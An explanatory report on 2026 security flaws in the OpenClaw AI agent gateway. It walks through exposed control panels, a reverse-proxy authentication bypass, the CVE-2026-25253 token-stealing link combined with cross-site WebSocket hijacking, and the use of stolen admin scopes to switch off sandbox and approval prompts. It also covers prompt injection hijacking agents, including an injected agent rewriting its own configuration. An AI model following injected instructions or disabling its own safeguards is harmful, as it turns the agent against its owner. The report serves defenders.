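# Security flaws in open-source personal AI agent gateways: hijacking, failed authentication, and why one patch is not enough

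## What an agent gateway is and how it decides whom to trust

A personal AI agent gateway is a program that people run on their own computer or a rented server to connect chat apps such as Telegram and Slack to a large language model that can act for them. When the owner sends a request, the model selects the actions and the gateway carries them out, for example by running a command, opening a file, or sending a message from the owner's account. The gateway must hold the credentials for those accounts, so anyone who controls it also controls the agent and everything the agent can reach.

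In 2026, security researchers repeatedly found ways for outsiders to take control of agent gateways. Most of the cases concern OpenClaw, the best known of these programs. One flaw let a single link give away a gateway's access token, and another let a web page guess its password. Nearly all of the flaws involve the old computing problem of telling a server's owner from a stranger. This is harder than usual for an agent gateway because it takes instructions from many sources at once and can do a great deal with them.

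### OpenClaw and its names

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. It went by Clawd and Clawdbot, puns on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked for another name. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot in late January 2026 and OpenClaw within days, writing in the announcement that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". The program may appear under any of these names in reports from those weeks.

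By then the project had over 100,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. According to Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, it rose from 9,000 to 100,000 stars in five days. A few weeks later it had more than 200,000. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, point out that this fame made OpenClaw a conspicuous target while it lacked a mature process for handling reports of flaws.

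On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source with OpenAI's support, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). The foundation now exists as a US non-profit with paid staff, and according to OpenClaw, Steinberger still makes the final technical decisions.

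### From a chat message to a command

The gateway is a server that two kinds of program connect to, clients and nodes. Clients send it instructions; they include the command line and the control panel, the gateway's own web page for chatting with the agent and changing its settings. Nodes are devices or companion apps, for example a Mac or an Android phone, that carry out instructions for the gateway, such as running commands, taking screenshots or using a camera. Both connect over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send messages at any time. By default, Luz explains, the server listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach.

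An owner who is away from home might ask the agent on Telegram how full the disk on their home Mac is. Suwansathit and colleagues traced the path of such a message through the code. It first reaches an adapter, a part of the program that handles only Telegram. The adapter checks whether the sender is on an allowlist, the owner's list of people whose messages the agent may act on. If so, the adapter works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts the message in the gateway's queue.

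The message goes from the queue to the agent runtime, the part of the program that communicates with the model. The runtime combines standing instructions, the instruction files of any installed skills (add-ons for particular tasks), the earlier conversation, and the new question into one long text. It sends this text to the model, which usually runs on the computers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it. Here, the request is to run a command that reports free disk space.

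The runtime handles some tool calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. A command for the Mac goes back to the gateway, which finds the Mac among the connected nodes and forwards the request. The node checks the command against a list of permitted commands, checks whether the owner has to approve it or already has, and runs it. Depending on the settings, the command runs either directly on the Mac or in a container, a sealed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. The output returns to the model, which may request more tool calls before it writes an answer. The adapter then sends the answer to Telegram.

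The adapter checks the sender, the node checks the command, and the gateway between them has to authenticate every program that connects. Suwansathit and colleagues see a weakness here: each layer makes its own trust decisions, often separately at each place in the code where one is needed, and no single policy governs them all. Because every other part relies on the gateway, a mistake there has wider effects than a mistake in one adapter, which stays local. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the gateway handles pairing, login and access as well as routing, so an error there determines who can influence everything behind it.

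### Tokens, pairing, scopes and the exception for local programs

The main safeguard for chat messages is an allowlist of approved senders. Under the pairing policy described in OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, an unknown sender receives a pairing code and cannot reach the agent until the owner approves the contact. This check is reliable only if the adapter identifies senders by something they cannot change.

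The control panel, command line and phone apps connect directly to the gateway rather than through an adapter, and must present a credential. This is usually an access token, a long random string that proves a client may connect. The owner can set a password instead. A long random token would take too long to guess, but people choose passwords they can remember, which are easier to guess, so a gateway that accepts a password also needs to limit wrong guesses.

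The token and the password are both shared secrets. Every client presents the same one, so the gateway cannot use it to tell who is calling. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* therefore treats anyone who presents the secret as a trusted operator of the whole gateway, which gives a thief who copies it the same access as the owner. On routes that use ordinary web requests, a caller with the secret gets the full default set of permissions even after asking for fewer.

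Pairing adds a second check that depends on the device. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, a device identifies itself by a cryptographic key pair. Each time it connects, the gateway sends it a fresh random value, and the device signs that value with its private key, which proves that it holds the key and is not replaying an old signature. A device new to the gateway has to wait for the owner's approval. The gateway then issues it a device token, valid only for the role and permissions the owner approved. The owner can revoke this token without affecting other clients.

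Those permissions are called scopes. A client requests the scopes it wants when it connects, and the gateway decides which to grant. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines them. A client with `operator.read` can see status, logs and conversations but change nothing. With `operator.write`, it can also send messages, invoke tools and pass commands to nodes. `operator.pairing` lets a client approve and remove devices, and `operator.approvals` lets it answer requests to run a command. The widest scope, `operator.admin`, includes all the others and is required to change the configuration.

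Some actions require more than one scope. Approving a node that offers no commands requires only `operator.pairing`, but approving one that can run system commands also requires `operator.admin`, because the approval gives the agent another machine to run commands on. A client should not gain a scope just by claiming it, and in most cases OpenClaw now clears the scopes claimed by an operator that connects without a device identity.

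OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single owner or a team whose members trust each other, and its scopes do not isolate those people from one another. Everyone who can write to an agent with tools shares the use of those tools, and by default an agent that runs outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway. Two people who do not trust each other need two gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines. This design is defensible for a personal assistant, and OpenClaw documents it openly, but it leaves little inside the gateway to slow an intruder down.

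When a client on the gateway's own machine asks to pair over the loopback address, the gateway can approve the request automatically. OpenClaw applies this exception mainly to direct loopback connections. A client that connects over the home network still needs approval, even if it runs on the same machine. The exception exists because a program running on the owner's machine under the owner's account can usually read the gateway's files anyway, and OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify those files as a trusted operator. Making the owner approve a connection from their own command line would be inconvenient and no safer.

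The reasoning fails for web browsers, which nearly everybody has open. A browser runs on the owner's machine, so its connections also come from the loopback address, but the code in its pages comes from whatever sites the owner visits.

### What the browser checks and what it leaves to the server

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data from another. Without it, if a user were logged in to their bank in another tab, any page could request their account balance and read the reply. To let other sites read its data, a server must send response headers that permit it, a mechanism known as cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

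This protection does not cover WebSockets. As Luz explains, a WebSocket starts with a web request to switch to a lasting connection. The browser adds an Origin header, which identifies the website that started the connection, but leaves the server to accept or reject the request. If the server ignores the header, the connection opens, and the page can both send messages and read what comes back. Any page can try this with any address the browser can reach, including the user's own machine.

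A server that checks the Origin header can detect connections from the wrong website, which protects it against hostile pages. The browser sets this header, and a page's scripts cannot change it. Other programs can put any value there, so the check does not protect against them and cannot replace a login.

Browser makers have begun to close the gap, but unevenly. When Luz compared the main browsers in February 2026, Chrome and Edge asked the user's permission before a public page could make ordinary requests to the local machine, but not yet before it could open a WebSocket. Firefox's prompt covered WebSockets too, but by default it appeared only for users who had chosen strict tracking protection. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSockets from secure pages, even to the loopback address. In most browsers, then, a page could try to connect to a gateway on the visitor's machine without showing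 the visitor anything.

An agent gateway that listens only on the loopback address keeps out other computers, but not a web page that the owner opens on the same computer. To block such a page, the gateway depends on its own check of the Origin header and on its login.

### Hijacking and prompt injection

An outsider can use prompt injection to turn an agent against its owner without logging in. Prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose owner asks it to summarise a web page. The page contains hidden instructions to disclose what the agent knows or to do something else entirely, and the model follows them. Every login check has worked as designed, because the owner did send the request and the gateway did receive the tool calls from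 its own model.

Wang and colleagues classify this as "agent goal hijack", a label that covers both hijacking proper and prompt injection, which have different remedies. In hijacking proper, an outsider gains the power to direct someone else's agent or change its settings, typically because the gateway's code contains a wrong assumption about who is calling. A programmer can correct that assumption. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, and Steinberger called it an unsolved problem for the whole industry when he announced the name OpenClaw. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the token theft, CVE-2026-25253, as a passing bug, and the danger from injected instructions as a lasting consequence of letting an agent act with its user's powers.

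The maintainers also use this distinction to sort incoming reports. OpenClaw does not accept prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability; a report has to show that the injected text got past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort reports, since no patch to the gateway will make the model itself resistant to injection. But it also means that the published list of flaws understates what can go wrong, because an owner's files can leak without any check failing.

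The two dangers can also combine. In the version that Eykholt and colleagues examined in February 2026, the agent's main session ran by default outside any sandbox and with the user's own privileges, so an injected instruction could in theory have led the agent to rewrite OpenClaw's settings or code and switch off its protections. A later notice in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a narrower way to do this. OpenClaw gave the model a tool for editing the gateway's configuration, but the list of settings it was forbidden to change was incomplete. After the fix, the model can change only a few harmless settings. The maintainers rated the flaw as high severity, even though only the owner's sessions could reach the tool, because under OpenClaw's security model, the model itself is not a trusted party.

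OpenClaw's safeguards treat the model as untrusted and the operator as trusted. A sandbox limits what the model's tool calls can touch, and an approval prompt shows the owner a command before it runs. Both protect the machine from the model, and both assume that the operator is the owner.

Anyone who holds the owner's token can use those controls. According to Luz, a client with administrator scopes on a gateway in February 2026 could write to the agent as its owner, read the full history of every conversation, change the configuration, set up scheduled jobs that keep running later, and send commands to nodes. The node's own security policy still applied to those commands, but the same client could first change the node's approval rules. An intruder can answer any approval prompt that appears, because `operator.admin` includes the scope for approvals. Often no prompt will appear, because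 in the standard setup for a single owner, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host without asking. OpenClaw describes this as a deliberate choice for convenience.

A stolen token does not defeat barriers that the gateway has no power to change. If the gateway runs under a separate user account or on a separate machine with few files and credentials, an intruder gets only what is there. OpenClaw recommends this kind of isolation for strong boundaries and calls its approval prompts guardrails. Its stated order of defence is first who may talk to the agent, then where the agent may act, and last the model, which the owner should assume others can manipulate. Because identity comes first, an error in the login check does more damage than an error almost anywhere else.

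### Advisories, CVEs and scores

Someone who finds such an error usually reports it privately to the maintainers and publishes it once a fix is available, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenClaw asks finders to report flaws by email and keep them private until the fix is out, and offers credit in return. The maintainers then publish a security advisory, which describes the flaw and lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month, so 2026.4.23 belongs to April 2026. Many flaws also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, though an advisory can exist without one. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker would exploit it and what the attacker would gain. OSV's *OpenClaw unpaired device identity can bypass operator pairing and self-assign operator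 scopes* (2026), for instance, describes a flaw that let a client claim administrator scopes before anyone had approved its device. It has a medium score of 5.3, partly because the attacker already needed the gateway's shared secret. The score doesn't reflect what a particular owner has connected to the gateway, which may matter more than the score if the agent has access to someone's email and files.

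## Control panels left open to the internet

The first 2026 case to draw wide attention came from the exception for local programs. In late January, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln used Shodan, a search engine for servers on the internet, to look for the control panel of the program then called Clawdbot. He found many panels that anyone could reach, and some required no login.

Accounts differ on how many panels O'Reilly found. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the discovery to 25 January and reports hundreds. HackingPassion, a security blog, reports over 1,800, of which eight were completely open, 47 had a working login and the rest fell in between. It is unclear whether the eight and the 47 come from the full 1,800 or from a smaller group that O'Reilly examined more closely, so the proportion of fully open panels is unknown.

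An open panel gave visitors nearly all of the owner's access. Constantinescu (2026) reports in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* that outsiders could view the configuration, copy API keys (the credentials a program uses to access an online service), browse entire private conversations and send messages in the owner's name. According to MITRE, the researcher also typed requests into the panel's chat window to make the agent use its skills, and thereby obtained root access (full administrator rights) inside the agent's container. Constantinescu adds that on a few installations, strangers could reportedly run commands on the host machine.

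*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traces the leaked credentials to the request that returns the gateway's configuration. The code never hid the secret fields because its developers assumed that anyone who had passed the login could be trusted. The reply contained the keys for the model providers, the credentials for Telegram, Discord and Slack, and the gateway's own access token. An intruder who copied that token could get back in after the owner closed the security hole, until the owner replaced the token.

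### How strangers came to look local

A reverse proxy is a server that accepts requests from outside and forwards them to another program. Owners who wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere often ran one, such as nginx or Caddy, on the same machine as the gateway. The proxy then forwarded strangers' requests to the gateway over the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. Because the gateway checked only the connection's source address, it treated these requests as if they came from a local program.

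Many proxies record the visitor's real address in a forwarding header, an extra line in the request. The gateway used this header only if the owner had listed the proxy in the `gateway.trustedProxies` setting, which was empty by default. This restriction was reasonable because any client can write a false address into the header. But when the gateway ignored the header, it used the loopback address instead, which was more dangerous than using the forwarded address.

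Fogel and Cohen found that, until 26 January, a second default let people connect without logging in if the gateway had neither a token nor a password. This was a modest risk while only programs on the owner's machine could connect. But if the gateway was behind a proxy, anyone who found its address could get in, and the gateway could also approve a stranger's new device without the owner's confirmation.

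Many people put their panels on the internet for convenience, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security-rating company Bitsight. Online influencers recommended renting a cloud server, and owners wanted to open the panel from anywhere. Owners who set the gateway to listen on every network interface and opened the panel over an unencrypted connection got an error, because browsers withheld the cryptography that the panel needed to identify the device. The error message suggested using an encrypted connection or a browser on the gateway's own machine, and it also named a setting that turned off the device check.

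Cruz saw two common ways around the obstacle. Some owners installed a reverse proxy, which could leave the panel with no login. Others changed the setting, which was easier and still required a token or password. However, the gateway accepted any secret they chose, even the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

### The repair and its gaps

O'Reilly wrote the fix himself, and it went into the code on 26 January. The patch by O'Reilly and Steinberger (2026), *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, stops the gateway from counting a connection as local if it carries a forwarding header and comes from a proxy the owner has not listed. If login is switched off as well, the gateway refuses the connection. It also logs a warning that identifies the setting the owner needs to correct. On the same day, according to Fogel and Cohen, the project began to require a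 token or password by default and removed the option of running without one.

The patched gateway recognises a proxy only by the forwarding header it adds, so it still mistakes a proxy that adds none for a local program. The new login requirement closes much of this gap because a stranger now needs the token, but the gateway may still accept a new device without the owner's approval. Even a listed proxy must overwrite any forwarding header the visitor sent, because a proxy that only adds to the header passes along whatever false address the visitor put there.

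Later flaws came from the same weakness. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) reported that a forged loopback address in the forwarding headers could pass as the client's origin even when the owner had listed the proxy. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) reported that a program on the gateway's machine could forge the headers a trusted proxy uses to identify the logged-in user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) records that the original mistake had arisen independently in an add-on for receiving chat messages.

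OpenClaw's *Network exposure* now describes a stricter rule. If a proxy on the same machine is not on the owner's list, the gateway rejects its requests on routes that need a login, even with the right password, because it cannot identify the sender. Any sign that a request was forwarded also prevents automatic pairing. Owners can again run the gateway without a login, but only by selecting that option, and a gateway with no login configured refuses WebSocket connections.

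These changes protect only people who install them, and attackers soon began looking for gateways without them. Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a gateway and records what visitors try, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some visitors ignored the language model and asked the gateway directly for its configuration, chat history and list of nodes. Others requested an old version of the connection protocol, apparently to find gateways that still lacked the January fixes. One address sent 67 per cent of the traffic, so there may have been only a handful of attackers. The honeypot could not measure how often the same attempts worked on real gateways.

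### How many gateways were exposed

A scanner sends a request to each public address and recognises the program from its reply. The Decoder reported an early scan in which an X user found 954 installations with open gateway ports. Within two weeks, scans of the whole internet were producing totals in the tens of thousands. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) and Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* both gave totals in that range, the latter using data from Shodan.

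The security-rating company SecurityScorecard produced the most quoted figures, which circulated in several versions. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the number of internet addresses, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* also gave the larger number of installations at those addresses. Cyera published a second estimate with a set of flaws it had found. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team, summarised Cyera's findings in *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*.

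| Date | Scanner | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | X user, in The Decoder | Scan for open gateway ports | 954 |
| 31 January 2026 | Censys | Internet-wide scanning | More than 21,000 |
| 27 January to 8 February 2026 | Bitsight, in Cruz | Daily scans of port 18789, added together | More than 30,000 |
| Early 2026, exact date not given | Cyera | Shodan search | 24,478 servers |
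| About 9 February 2026 | SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine | Live internet-wide scan | 28,663 addresses, 40,214 installations |
| February 2026 | SecurityScorecard, as widely quoted | Not stated | Over 135,000 in 82 countries |
| Published after 23 April 2026 | Cyera, in ThaiCERT | Not stated | 65,000 to 180,000, also quoted as about 245,000 |

Some of the best-known figures are unreliable. News reports often paired 15,200 installations vulnerable to remote code execution with the total of 135,000, which would make about 11 per cent vulnerable. But SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4 per cent, and BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* gives the 15,200 as part of a total of just over 40,000. The 35.4 per cent figure fits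 exactly if the total was 42,900, the number of panels Rao reports in *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care*.

The claim that 63 per cent of exposed installations had no authentication looks like a misquotation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63 per cent were vulnerable, but a gateway that requires a password can still be vulnerable if it runs outdated code. Cyera's figure of 245,000 is the sum of 65,000 and 180,000, which ThaiCERT presents as the two ends of a range. If both estimate the same population, adding them counts many servers twice.

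Even a careful count of exposed gateways can include protected ones. Cardiet (2026), in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, separates gateways that are reachable at a public address, those that a scanner can recognise by their reply, and those that let a visitor in without valid credentials. A scanner can count a gateway from its login page alone, and Cardiet notes that many of the systems in widely shared screenshots were visible but protected. To test whether a login keeps intruders out, a researcher would have to try to get past it on a stranger's machine. Bitsight did not try this, so its count of 30,000 does not measure how many panels were open.

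The totals can also be too high for simpler reasons. Bitsight counted distinct installations over 13 days. People were constantly starting and abandoning servers during that period, so fewer than 30,000 were online at any one time, and a server that changed its address could be counted twice. SecurityScorecard's figures work out to about 1.4 installations per address. Honeypots like Fogel and Cohen's also inflate the totals because they are designed to look like real gateways.

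But a scan can also miss installations. Bitsight's daily scan checked only port 18789, the gateway's default. A reverse proxy normally receives traffic on the standard web ports and leaves the gateway's own port closed to the outside, so the scan would have missed most installations with O'Reilly's flaw. Public discussion was even less careful. Cruz found that a popular map of OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

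The names on the panels are more informative than the totals, because software with an old name usually lacks the fixes that came with or after the new one. Of the 42,900 panels in Rao's article, 39.5 per cent still had the title Clawdbot and 38.5 per cent Moltbot, both old names. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations grow after the second renaming, and could not explain why people were still setting up a version that could run without a login. None of these counts comes from the second half of 2026, so they cannot show how many gateways are exposed today.

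### A flaw in the code or a bad setting

Constantinescu called the January case "a classic deployment misconfiguration", while the patch that fixed it has "auth bypass" in its title. Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, lists two problems: users who left panels on the internet without a password, and a flaw in how the gateway handled loopback connections behind a proxy. Tenable's account is the most useful of the three because the two problems need different fixes. Developers can fix the loopback flaw for everyone who updates, but only the owner can decide whether a panel belongs on the public internet.

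There is a reasonable case for blaming owners. The gateway listened only on the loopback address unless they changed that setting, and Cardiet notes that the installer warned them of the agent's powers and stopped if they declined. Cardiet thinks most real failures came from configuration, and that people who don't understand proxies should not run such a program on a public server.

Yet the patch shows that the maintainers could have prevented the worst outcome. After the update, the gateway rejected strangers under the same incomplete proxy setup that had let them in, provided the proxy added the usual header. Running a web service behind a proxy is also so common that developers should expect it. The owner's missing setting contributed to the exposure, but the code was also flawed because it treated clients as local when that setting was missing.

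Responsibility for weak passwords is more evenly shared, because the owner picks the password but the program can reject a bad one. OpenClaw now rejects blank secrets and the placeholders from its own examples, and its audit command warns about any secret shorter than 24 characters. Owners can still ignore that warning, and Cruz observed that people click through setup screens to get a new tool running.

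Unlike an ordinary installation, the container images accept connections from outside by default, because a program that listened only on the loopback address inside its container would be hard to reach even from the host. OpenClaw's *Security* tells owners to combine this default with a login. Docker, the most common container software, sends traffic for published ports through its own forwarding rules. The owner's firewall rules may therefore not apply, and an owner who follows reasonable instructions can still end up with an open port.

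The maintainers have had more success where they removed owners' reasons for choosing a bad setting. The control panel now creates its device identity without the browser feature that unencrypted pages lacked, so owners no longer have to switch off pairing to make the page load. But if an owner deliberately put the panel on the internet behind a short password, installing the newest version leaves it exposed, and the owner will not learn of the problem from a security advisory.

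## A link that gave away the access token (CVE-2026-25253)

The owners in the January scans had put their control panels on the internet. In the same week, two security companies independently found a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that also affected people who ran OpenClaw only on their own computer. If a user had signed in to the control panel and later opened a malicious web page in the same browser, the page could obtain the gateway's access token and use it to run commands on the user's machine.

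### Three steps that were harmless alone

The control panel runs in the browser and connects to a gateway, normally the one that served the page. The panel also accepted a gateway address as part of its own link, which is convenient for a developer working on the panel who wants to connect it to a different gateway.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the theft through three pieces of code in separate files. One piece read the gateway address from the link and saved it as the panel's new setting. The next connected to the saved address as soon as the page loaded. The last put the stored access token into the message that opens a connection. Each step has an ordinary purpose, and a reviewer who read any one of the files would have found little to object to. Together, they let whoever wrote the link decide where the token went.

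Nothing in the code tied the token to the address of the gateway it was for, so when the address in the panel's settings changed, the panel sent the old token to the new server.

The link made the panel's own code read the token and send it to the attacker. The attacker's page could not read the token itself, because the browser's same-origin policy stops one site from reading another site's stored data. According to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, the message also contained the identifier and public key of the owner's device. It did not contain the private key, so the attacker could not pose as that device and had to connect as a new one.

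The theft worked only if someone had signed in to the panel in that browser, as OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) notes. An owner who had only messaged the agent on Telegram had no token in the browser to steal. Owners who used a password may also have been safer. According to the documentation in OpenClaw's *fix: harden control ui framing + ws origin*, a later code change, the panel saved tokens in the browser but kept passwords only in memory. SonicWall, however, lists both as saved.

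### The browser as a bridge

If the gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could use the stolen token to log in from any computer, read the owner's messages and act in the owner's name. But most people ran OpenClaw on the loopback address, where an outsider could not reach it even with a valid token.

Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher who investigated the finding, got around this with a second flaw. The gateway did not check the Origin header on WebSocket connections, so a page from any website could connect to the gateway through the visitor's browser. This is called cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

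The other company, Ethiack, built its attack the same way. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes a malicious page that uses two browser windows. One window opens the victim's control panel through a link that sets the attacker's server as the gateway, and the panel sends its token to that server. The other window stays on the attacker's site, fetches the token from the attacker's server, and connects to the gateway on the victim's machine. The gateway accepts this connection, which comes from the loopback address with the correct token.

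The script in the second window also had to sign the gateway's login challenge as a new device. Depthfirst reports that the victim did not have to approve anything, probably because the gateway applied its exception for local programs.

An attacker needed both flaws to take over a gateway that listened only on the loopback address. The missing Origin check let a hostile page connect to the gateway, and the stolen token let it log in. A firewall that blocked incoming traffic didn't stop the attack, because the victim's browser started both connections from the inside. Most browsers didn't warn the user either. According to depthfirst, the whole attack took milliseconds once the page had opened.

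### Why the sandbox and approval prompts did not help

Levin also wanted to show that an attacker could run any command on the victim's computer. Two safeguards, the approval prompts and the container in which OpenClaw could run commands, appeared to prevent this.

Both safeguards are gateway settings that a client can change over the same kind of connection the control panel uses. The stolen token carried the scopes `operator.admin` and `operator.approvals`, which permit those changes. Levin's script used one request to switch off the prompts and another to move the agent's commands out of the container. It could then ask the gateway to run a command. The gateway was following valid instructions from a client with administrator rights, so the script did not have to break out of the container or exploit a flaw in the approval system.

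Depthfirst describes the approval prompts as on by default, which does not match OpenClaw's account of its standard setup for a single owner. The difference hardly matters here, since the prompts added at most one request to the attack. In Ethiack's version, the script logged in and sent the agent a chat message asking it to run the command, instead of requesting the command directly. A model that resists prompt injection would offer little protection, because the message came through the owner's own channel.

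The Hacker News asked Levin whether letting clients manage the safety features through the gateway's interface was a limitation of the architecture. Levin replied that the problem lay in the purpose of those defences, which was "to contain malicious actions of an LLM", for example after a prompt injection. Levin added that users might expect them to stop this attack or at least limit the damage, but they do not.

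Levin's answer explains the failure well, but the architecture also contributed to it. OpenClaw could have required something beyond the token before letting a client weaken the sandbox, such as a confirmation at the machine's command line. This would have made it harder for an intruder with a stolen token to take control of the whole computer. It would also have made the panel less convenient, and it would not have protected the messages and keys that an intruder could read without running any command.

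### Two discoveries in one week

Ethiack, a security testing company, set up its own OpenClaw gateway and gave its AI tester, Hackian, only the web address. Hackian recovered much of the panel's source code from a source map, a debugging file that the gateway served with the panel. It then found that a link could change the gateway address and that the panel would send the token to the new address. This took about 1 hour 40 minutes.

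Depthfirst started from the source code. Its automated analysis connected the three steps across the files, and Levin then found the missing Origin check and built the full attack. Both companies use this case to advertise their tools, so their accounts of how much the tools did alone deserve some caution. OpenClaw's maintainers confirmed the flaw itself and patched it. Branquinho points out that attackers can use AI too, and a flaw that a tool can find in an afternoon is unlikely to stay secret for long.

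| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 13:21 | Hackian starts testing a live gateway |
| 26 January, 15:05 | Hackian confirms the flaw |
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports it to the maintainers |
| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a proposed fix at their request |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The fix enters OpenClaw's main code |
| 29 January | Date of Ethiack's public post |
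| 30 January | OpenClaw releases version 2026.1.29 |
| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its report; the CVE entry appears at 22:34 |
| 2 February, 23:41 | The project's advisory appears in GitHub's public database |

The maintainers had a fix in the code about two days after Ethiack's report. It is unclear which company found the flaw first. Depthfirst's post mentions that another person had reported the same bug, but gives no date for the company's own discovery or report. The Hacker News credits Levin with the discovery, while the CVE entry links to both companies' posts.

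The flaw's disclosure was less orderly than its repair. Ethiack's post is dated one day before the release that contained the fix, and it links to complete attack code. The company later updated the post and may have added the code then. If the code was there from the start, attackers had a working method before most owners had a packaged update to install. GitHub's database also received two entries for the flaw. OSV's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026) shows that the first appeared early on 2 February and that GitHub withdrew it that evening, about three hours before the project's own advisory entered the database.

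The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8, which counts as high. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, without special conditions or an account, and could gain full access to data, change it and shut the system down. The score would be 9.8 if the victim did not have to open a page or link. On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that public attack code existed but listed no known attacks.

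Depthfirst says version 2026.1.24-1 was the last vulnerable one, but OSV and the CVE entry list every version before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. The wider range is safer to rely on. OpenClaw's *Changelog* lists two releases between those versions, and the later one, 2026.1.24-3, contained O'Reilly's fix for gateways behind a proxy. Owners who installed that fix promptly were therefore still vulnerable to the malicious link.

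### What version 2026.1.29 changed

The January patch changed one of the three steps. When a link contains a new gateway address, the panel now asks the user to confirm it before connecting. A malicious page can still open such a link, but the token stays in the browser unless the user confirms the address.

This stops the automatic theft, but it relies on the user's judgement. Someone who has just followed a link promising a useful feature may well confirm an unfamiliar address. An attacker could also try clickjacking, placing the panel in an invisible frame on a hostile page so that a click meant for something else lands on the confirmation button. OpenClaw later blocked clickjacking in the same code change that added the Origin check. The panel now instructs browsers not to display it inside other pages, and it ignores a gateway address in the link if it is running in a frame.

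SonicWall compared the code and found that version 2026.1.29 added only the confirmation, and that the Origin check came in "later updates". The release notes for 2026.1.29 mention neither change. An owner who read them to decide whether to update would have found several other security fixes but nothing about a stolen token. The maintainers may have deliberately withheld this information until the advisory was published.

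The exact release that introduced the check is hard to establish. The notes for versions 2026.2.1 to 2026.2.6 do not list it either. According to Zeroverse AI, a machine-written analysis and a weak source on its own, version 2026.2.1 still logged the Origin header without checking it, which agrees with SonicWall's account. So for at least a short time, owners who had installed the fix for CVE-2026-25253 had a gateway that still accepted connections from any website that could supply the token or password.

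The new check accepts a connection if the page came from the gateway's own address or from a site the owner has listed. To accommodate developers, it also accepts a connection if both the page and the gateway are on loopback addresses, so pages served by other programs on the owner's machine are accepted too. The gateway rejects all other connections, including those with a missing or invalid Origin header.

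At first, OpenClaw applied these rules only to clients that identified themselves as the control panel or its web chat. It makes sense to treat the command line differently, because it is not a browser and has no website to name in an Origin header. But according to OSV, before version 2026.2.25 a hostile page could get past the check and guess the gateway's password.

Other changes addressed the assumption behind the theft more directly. Since version 2026.2.3, OpenClaw has required explicit credentials when a caller overrides the gateway address, so that it does not send stored ones to the new address by default. OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)* now describes a panel that keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address. Tying a token to an address protects users better than a warning because it does not rely on the user recognising a malicious server.

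GitLab's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026) reported in March that the Mac app also exposed the token, along with the password, by putting both into the link it used to open the panel. Both were then visible in the browser's address bar, and the panel saved the token where scripts running in the panel could later read it. OpenClaw fixed this separately. None of these updates cancels a token that an attacker has already copied, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

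### Gateway addresses from tool calls and network searches

Like the control panel, the tool that OpenClaw's agent uses to work with the gateway accepted a gateway address from an unreliable source. Before version 2026.2.14, a call to this tool could set the address. GCVE's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) records this flaw as CVE-2026-26322. Miggo, which reproduces the advisory, credits a reporter with the username p80n-sec.

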